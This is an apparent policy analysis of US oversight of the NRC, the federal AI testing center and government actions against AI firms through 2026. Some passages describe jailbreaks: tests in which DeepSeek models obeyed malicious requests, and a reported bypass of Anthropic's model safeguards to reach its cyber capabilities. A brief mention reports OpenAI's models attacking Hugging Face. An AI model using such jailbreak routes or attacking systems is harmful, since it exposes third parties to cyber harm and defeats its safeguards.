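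In June 2025 Trump became the first president to fire a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had publicly stressed the importance of the agency's independence. Trump's team said that "all organizations are more effective when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Though this is an ordinary view of management, Congress had set up a separate commission so that someone could disagree with the administration when a reactor looked unsafe.

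A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* made such dismissals much harder to challenge. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC as one of the agencies at risk. It also cites Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, who strongly doubts that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity markets, would again resist efforts by Trump to favor coal, as it did in his first term.

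The Department of Energy also pressured the NRC. In the summer of 2025, Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined the government through Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, led a meeting of department officials. According to records that ProPublica reviewed, he told them, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." The department had inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power and the NRC its job of regulating it, so an official from the promoting agency expected to direct the regulator. Cohen also handed out hats from a reactor startup, Valar Atomics, to NRC staff whose job included monitoring such companies.

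Cohen's remark is evidence of what he expected, but it doesn't show that commissioners approved a particular reactor because they were told to. Some of the pressure was ordinary policy. A president who wants more nuclear power may reasonably ask for quicker decisions, especially after Congress has asked for them too. Helping one startup because of its political connections would be different, and the hats are worrying mainly because they make the two harder to distinguish. Ho Nieh, who became the NRC's chairman in January 2026, defended its autonomy with the phrase *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, which is the title of Acharya (2026). He also said that rising demand for power required regulators to act more quickly.

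### Faster reviews with fewer people

The NRC did become faster. In September 2026 it approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, after 14 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 36 months for the same license. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency could meet such targets because it was mostly reviewing applications one at a time. He expected trouble when several arrived together, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

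The agency also shrank by about 16 percent, from 2,957 employees in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most of the losses were voluntary retirements. GAO's *Nuclear Power* also reports that Congress had given the NRC three new powers to hire and reward staff, and that in two years the NRC had used only one, to pay $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. Freedom Bunker points out that the NRC itself let only four employees go, and that most of the people GAO interviewed weren't worried about safety. Those interviewed included NRC officials, who were judging their own agency. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reported that Crowell told the Senate the people leaving were the most experienced.

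Cuts to inspections may matter more than quick licenses, because they affect reactors that are already running. Nilsen reported in March 2026 that the NRC was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40 percent but keep the inspectors stationed at each plant. One employee told her that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

The NRC's treatment of radiation was more mixed. Trump had dismissed as unscientific the model in which even the smallest dose carries some risk of cancer. In July 2026 the agency proposed dropping the rule that operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and using fixed limits instead. Nieh said this wouldn't lower safety standards, but Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said it would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. Lyman also said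 the agency had correctly reaffirmed that no dose is safe, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). If he is right, the NRC yielded on what to require of companies but not on its estimate of the danger, and critics could use that estimate against the new rule.

Public comments also made some difference. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies reuse safety data from reactors tested by the Energy and Defense departments. Critics feared this would bypass independent review, and the agency added a passage confirming that its safety standards still applied. In November it set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a license. It dropped two earlier proposals, including limits on representation by non-lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

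Later that month the NRC moved to narrow the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer automatically review license renewals or check the agency's safety research every three years. It would also lose its right to recommend a new safety rule and get an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supports the change, which takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The commissioners would mostly decide for themselves when to request a review, and the president can now probably dismiss them if he dislikes what they do with the advice.

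## The US testing center under two administrations

The White House put pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission even though the commission had its own statute, about 2,500 employees and half a century of licensing decisions. The American AI testing center has none of these. Congress didn't create it, so a president or commerce secretary can change its name, purpose and leaders without a vote, and since 2025 they have changed all three. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

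| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Mandate | Test models for dangers and write safety guidance | Test for security risks, act as industry's main contact, support US competitiveness | The same as CAISI's |
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision, no statute | Commerce Department decision, no statute | Commerce Department decision, no statute |
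| Yearly funding | $10 million | $10 million, plus a loan in 2026 | $10 million |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly until February 2025 | In 2026: Collin Burns, Chris Fall, then Arvind Raman (acting) | No permanent director |
| Published evaluations | Joint tests with Britain of Anthropic and OpenAI models | Included a comparison of Chinese and American models; ended in June 2026 | None by November 2026 |

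### From safety institute to industry contact

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required NIST to write guidance on testing AI models, and the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST soon afterwards. The order also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The institute's own testing was voluntary from the start. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving it access to their models before and after release.

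Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The Commerce Department chose to keep the institute, and in June Lutnick renamed it CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had renegotiated the agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Lutnick had also made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, which makes it sound partly like a service for the companies it examines.

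The center's testing seems to have changed less than its mandate. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do when they weren't refusing requests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the center's role who said it was still testing and doing research as it had under Biden. But a new mandate can affect what managers do with a result even if the engineers run the same tests.

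The administration could rename the center in autumn 2026 without asking Congress because no statute named it. The order behind the renaming, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), applies to websites, reports and other documents that have no basis in statute, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

### Which results the public saw

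In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The center's best-known report under Trump, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It concluded that DeepSeek's were less capable and much easier to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

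Some supporters of openly available models thought the report served trade rivalry more than safety. They have some grounds for suspicion, since the center's duties include ensuring American dominance of international standards. In its May 2026 announcement, CAISI also said its agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A defender of the report could reply that American companies can download DeepSeek's models and build products on them, so the government has good reason to test them whatever its officials think of China. Outside experts can also repeat the tests, because anyone can download the models.

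This is a good answer to the suspicion that the numbers are wrong, but the center could also mislead people by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it finds a serious weakness in both a Chinese model and an American one but publishes only the Chinese result. Everything it published would be true, but customers might conclude that the American model was safer. The center has published only a fraction of its evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

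The center could become more outspoken about foreign models than American ones without any official intending it, because it has no compulsory powers. American developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily and could stop if a report embarrassed them, but the center needs no permission to write about a model it has downloaded. This incentive is a mild form of capture, and it would exist under a president of either party.

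### Three leaders in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the government removed him after four days. Nobody disputes his hiring or removal, but the reasons come from unnamed officials. They were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward the company. Either concern about a conflict of interest or hostility to Anthropic would have led to this decision.

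The administration kept the center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. This slightly supports hostility as the explanation, because it means the administration didn't object to everyone who had worked for a major developer. But a director has more power than a technical head, and an official could reasonably hold the director to a stricter standard.

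Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, so the administration had little reason to doubt his loyalty. He resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. There is no public evidence that anyone pushed him out. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who already ran the center's parent institute, became acting director. The center still had no permanent leader in November.

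The center also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The center stopped publishing evaluations in June. The halt is publicly visible, but the claim that officials ordered it rests on unnamed sources. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a copy of the Associated Press report from November. The White House didn't respond to the reporter's specific questions about the center.

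Security concerns might partly explain the center's silence, but it could have published its overall findings without the sensitive details. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish the results. That system would make it hard for a carmaker's friends in government to hide a bad result.

The unpublished results don't seem to have had much influence inside the government either. The center apparently tested Anthropic's model shortly before the administration restricted it in June. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders, in which the evaluations seem to have had little effect. Its account relies partly on other news reports, and the tests could have influenced the decision in ways that reporters didn't see.

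The center's work also rarely appears in the safety documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The American testers may have made findings that are classified, but the public has almost no evidence of what they contributed.

### Moving closer to the president

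In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) takes this from The Information, a news website that cited a White House official. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described a less formal reporting arrangement. Both reports describe control moving toward the president, but they rest on anonymous sources and differ on how formal the change was.

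The White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the center's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Burns arrived and left, so the White House may have helped run the center well before the planned move.

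The coordination argument is stronger than its critics may admit. If White House officials decide what happens to a model while the testers sit in another department, the test results may arrive late or go unread. The events of June suggest that this was a real problem. Testers who work near the decision-makers can explain why a result is alarming before those officials commit themselves.

But she will also learn which result they are hoping for. Suppose her team gets a model to complete a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. She could reasonably call this a serious capability or an unreliable one. If her boss has already told a company that its model will go on sale next week, she has a reason to call it unreliable. Publishing the three-in-ten figure would let other experts judge it, but the center had stopped publishing before the planned move. Moving testers closer to the president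 while keeping their results secret is therefore riskier than making either change alone.

Supporters of the move also hoped it would bring the center more money. In 2026 the center had about $15 million to spend, made up of its usual $10 million and part of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the center would benefit from more resources and that experts who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to attract them for temporary "tours of duty" in government.

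One of the center's prospective supervisors supported more funding, but he said so months before the reported move, and Congress controls the regular budget. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company may want a competent tester so that customers trust its models, and it may also prefer a voluntary federal center to a regulator that could stop a release.

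Turnover at the White House soon affected the plan. Cairncross left in November, reportedly after Stephen Miller, a senior Trump aide, argued that he lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, then became acting national cyber director until the Senate could consider a permanent one (MeriTalk, *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). It isn't clear whether the center's officials now report to Clayton, who also runs the president's AI task force. If they do, the same person would receive the test results and help decide AI policy.

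### Orders, an accord and a task force

Federal policy on testing kept changing. After Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model review, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with him on September 29. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as a form of self-regulation.

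The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open making these steps law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

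By early November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. It gave some details on December 3, when members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories. Besides the deadlines for auditors and minimum standards, the White House said each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. The companies also agreed to announce, by the end of December, a process to keep their models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, CNA reported. These dates make the accord easier to check, because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company that misses a date faces no legal penalty, and because the agreement is voluntary, officials can criticize one company's delay and ignore another's.

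Trump formed the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4 and said it would coordinate the government's work to keep America ahead in AI. Clayton leads it, with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Congress designed the FTC so that a president couldn't direct it, but its chairman now helps run a presidential task force on an industry the agency investigates.

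According to media reports, the task force's charter gives it 120 days to report, which would mean early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The report is supposed to cover risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and the investor David Sacks as an outside participant. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. A future president could disband it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

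Clayton said in an interview that "the risk of not being first is high". A task force led by someone with that view will probably be reluctant to delay American models. That reluctance would be ordinary policy, not politicization, unless the task force made an exception for a particular company.

The charter reportedly also covers whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. In January 2025 the same president ended a legal requirement to report safety tests. The two requirements differ, but policy changed direction within one administration, so a change of party can't explain the shift. A more likely cause is the events in between, including OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had carried out a cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face. Because the technology became more dangerous during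 the same period, the center's history is weak evidence about the effects of elections.

### Does trust depend on who is president?

If people trust AI oversight only when their own party runs it, even honest test results will not reassure about half the country. There is some evidence that trust depends on party in this way. In spring 2025, a few months after Trump returned to office, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A little over half of Republicans did, but only slightly more than a third of Democrats.

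A single survey can't show that trust depends on the president's party, because Republicans might also have been more trusting than Democrats under a Democratic president. Researchers would need to ask the same people the same question before and after the presidency changes party. Pew's long-running polls show that each party's supporters trust the federal government more when their own president is in office. Trust in AI regulators may well follow the same pattern, though voters probably think about them less than about the government as a whole.

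People can distrust the officials and still want rules. *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, in National Law Review, reports that 66 percent of registered voters in an October 2026 survey wanted more AI regulation, and describes the support as broad and bipartisan. A Democrat could want strict testing and still doubt a favorable result from Trump's testers, and a Republican could feel the same under the next Democratic president. Publishing the data would help both, because each could ask an expert they trust to review it.

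### What the midterms changed

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that control of both houses lets them investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. The election hasn't yet affected the center directly, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027.

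The election result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI oversight. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argued that AI hadn't decided most people's votes but had mattered in some local races and ballot measures. This weakens the argument that elections are enough to hold a president accountable for AI decisions.

Hearings could soon reveal more about the center than any published source has. From January, Democratic committee leaders will be able to demand documents and testimony. They could request the evaluations that the center stopped publishing and ask officials under oath who ordered it to stop. But they might also press the testers for results that could damage companies close to Trump. A center that answers informally to the White House and fears a hostile committee would face political pressure from both.

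Passing a law will be harder. The morning after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump can also veto a bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with Hashim's highest numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. They might do better by attaching AI provisions to a spending or defense bill that the president needs.

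The center is one of the few parts of AI policy on which such a deal looks possible. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would give the center a basis in law and $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying it was too early to know the right figure. Transformer's sources also cited a House rule that prevented the committee from going above $20 million. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins, someone will have to reintroduce it.

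Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat expected to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to go further. Her framework calls for enforceable safety standards developed by NIST, the center's parent institute, along with independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Enforceable standards would make the work of both bodies more consequential. Companies and politicians would also have a stronger reason to influence that work, since companies can't ignore binding rules the way they can ignore unwelcome advice.

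Transformer argues that putting the center into law would help protect it from political influence and stop a hostile administration from abolishing it. The second claim is more convincing, because a president would find it harder to abolish a center that Congress had created. A secure future might also help the center recruit. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a statute probably couldn't have stopped the White House from removing Burns if his job involved executive power. It also wouldn't have kept the evaluations public unless it specifically required publication. And a law about the testing center alone wouldn't change the Commerce Department's other powers, including the export controls that it used against Anthropic in June.

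## Government powers used against AI companies

The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's newest models offline is one of four cases in which federal officials used, or threatened to use, existing powers on AI developers. The laws behind these powers deal with military suppliers, exports and deceptive business practices. Congress didn't write them with frontier AI in mind, so they don't define when a model is too dangerous to release. The table answers the same five questions about each case.

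| | Pentagon and Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's Sol | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used | Supply-chain laws and a ban across agencies | Export-control letter | Request, with no known order | Purchasing rules, consumer-protection law |
| Reason given | Claude might fail in a military system | A way around the model's safeguards | Safety issues, not described publicly | Models should be accurate and neutral |
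| Evidence published | A good deal, because Anthropic sued | None by the government | None | Examples of past bias |
| Similar companies | Others accepted the Pentagon's terms | Only Anthropic received the order | OpenAI was asked, not ordered | Purchasing rules cover all suppliers |
| Courts or outside experts | Two courts disagree | Security experts objected | No known review | Free-speech objections |

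### A contract dispute becomes a security risk

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do for surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

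On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

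The formal designation followed on March 3, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her in March. Lin (2026) added that the Pentagon could still switch to another supplier if it did so lawfully. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had handed over the records behind its decision. The only rationale in them was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, and he wrote it after two of the three measures had been taken. The government had also dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude after installation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

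That left a lack of trust, which the government blamed partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticizing them, in violation of the First Amendment. The Pentagon's own conduct supported this conclusion, since right after calling Anthropic a danger, it kept negotiating a contract with the company and said "we are very close here".

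The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, partly because it was applying a different statute. The law in Lin's case requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

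But the judges also understood the events differently. Lin viewed them as retaliation for speech, and described the Pentagon's terms of use as a contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Katsas viewed them as a buyer excluding a supplier that had rejected an essential term. He thought the company was "willing and able" to enforce the terms of use through training, so a defense system might "fail to engage" when soldiers needed it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, though the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

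Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its AI. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In April, she and the other two judges had refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case went on, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during an active conflict.

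On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

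For now both rulings stand. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the measures challenged in her court, but the designation under the 2018 act remains in force, so contractors must still keep Claude out of their defense work (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

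The Pentagon has a partial answer to the charge of unequal treatment. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and a buyer may prefer suppliers that accept its terms. This explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why agencies with no weapons had to stop too, or why a company that sells the army office furniture couldn't use Claude for its own accounts. Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's direct competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

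### Three weeks of export controls

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of its more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected users because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Fable 5 was supposed to pass risky requests on cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. The company had briefed the government for two months before the launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for particular exports. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* discusses the letter with Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including some Anthropic employees, could use either of two Anthropic models. The requirement applied even inside the United States, because export law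 can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce cited its power over emerging technologies and the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get the models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to claim that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. McGuire notes that the Biden administration had also controlled exports of models but generally avoided applying such rules to foreigners in the United States.

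The security concern seems to have been a jailbreak. Another American company had told senior officials that its researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and reach its full cyber capabilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. ChinaTalk reports that the warning came in a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that a demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws, all already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, according to *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* in The Indian Express.

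Accounts of what happened differ. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) notes that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

The China report, if true, would help explain why officials chose export controls. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and barring a Canadian engineer from her own employer's model does not fix it. Officials may have known that Anthropic would have to switch everything off, or they may simply have used the fastest power available.

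Within days, a large group of cybersecurity experts objected that the government had undermined efforts to improve cybersecurity without a compelling justification, according to Wilf-Townsend's summary of their argument. People who defend networks use such models to find flaws before attackers do, so withdrawing a model from everyone deprives defenders of it too. Allies also objected. At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies and the economies that depend on them would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight.

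The controls ended in stages. On June 26, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after a review. Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, but Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions later that month. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Because the government kept its original finding secret, outsiders can't tell whether the new safeguards addressed it.

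The opinion piece *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that the government couldn't keep one company's models off the market while others offered similar capabilities. This assumes Anthropic was right about its competitors' models, which is disputed. Officials may also have lifted the controls because Anthropic had added safeguards, which it did in under three weeks and which might have been all officials wanted.

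### The changes to Sol

The government treated OpenAI more gently, at least in form. Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook wrote in July that the company had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, but they didn't report what the changes were.

Some details may come from a company that Mondaq doesn't name but whose description fits OpenAI. On June 26 the company said it had shown the government its next models before launch and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names officials had seen. It called this a short-term step and the best way to reach more customers within weeks.

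OpenAI and Anthropic both called the government's actions excessive for the safety issues officials had identified. Companies usually dislike restrictions on their products, so these objections are weak evidence that the requests were unreasonable. OpenAI's objection does suggest that it made changes it wouldn't have chosen.

A request like this is harder to review than an order. Commerce's letter to Anthropic cited legal grounds that a court could have examined, but if an official asks a company to change a model and the company agrees, there may be no order to challenge, even though the company knows what happened to a competitor two weeks earlier. The Cato Institute uses "jawboning" for this kind of pressure, in which companies negotiate because they fear what the government might otherwise do.

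The different treatment of the two companies has several possible explanations. OpenAI may have agreed to changes that Anthropic refused. Officials may have learned of the problem with Sol before its release, when a delay disrupts fewer customers, but learned of the problem with Fable only after its release. Or they may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The public record doesn't rule out any of these.

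### Political content

Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. As an example of a model that failed to meet them, Trump cited one that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. A supplier that breaks the rules can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal. The order applies only to federal purchases, and Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market.

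Officials have good reason to want accurate answers from software they pay for, and the rules apply to every supplier. But the order's examples of ideological bias all concern diversity, equity and inclusion, so a supplier can guess which kind of slant officials are most likely to notice. Officials can also use the word "woke" in disputes unrelated to how a chatbot answers political questions. Trump applied it to Anthropic in February 2026, during a dispute about surveillance and weapons.

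The FTC could apply a similar policy to the private market. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against companies that deceive consumers, and the Cato Institute reports that the agency intends to pursue AI companies whose ideological bias it considers deceptive. This could be ordinary consumer protection, for example if a company advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly trains it to favor one party. But if the FTC treats bias itself as deception, its officials will have to decide what counts as a neutral answer about immigration or abortion. Cato also objects that many uses of AI involve speech protected by the First Amendment, and that a later administration could use the same power against models that it thinks spread misinformation.

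The FTC is meanwhile investigating the AI industry's safety. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. According to Cato, the FTC is looking into how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July. That attack is a good reason to investigate, and the broad scope makes the investigation look less like it is aimed at one company.

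The risk comes from giving the same officials authority over both AI safety and chatbots' political answers. An AI company answering the FTC's questions about a security failure may make its chatbot friendlier to the president without anyone at the FTC asking. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could fire a commissioner for trying to keep the two matters separate. There is no public evidence that the FTC has used its safety investigation to influence chatbots' answers, but a company that changed them out of caution would be unlikely to say so.

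### "Cooperate"

In October 2026, the day after the first full meeting of the president's AI task force, Michael said the government could use export controls again (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). As a vice chair of the task force, he is responsible for the government's relationship with the AI companies and for how they report incidents.

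Asked in an interview whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, Emil Michael said they were. He pointed to earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of certain technologies, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including the Justice Department. He also said that in June the government found out that someone had jailbroken a model, Anthropic refused to pull it back, and within two hours the company was under export controls (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

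If this is accurate, officials asked first and issued an order only after a refusal. Anthropic's public statement gives a different impression, that the order arrived without specifying the security concern. Both accounts could be true, since officials might have made a demand by phone without explaining much about why.

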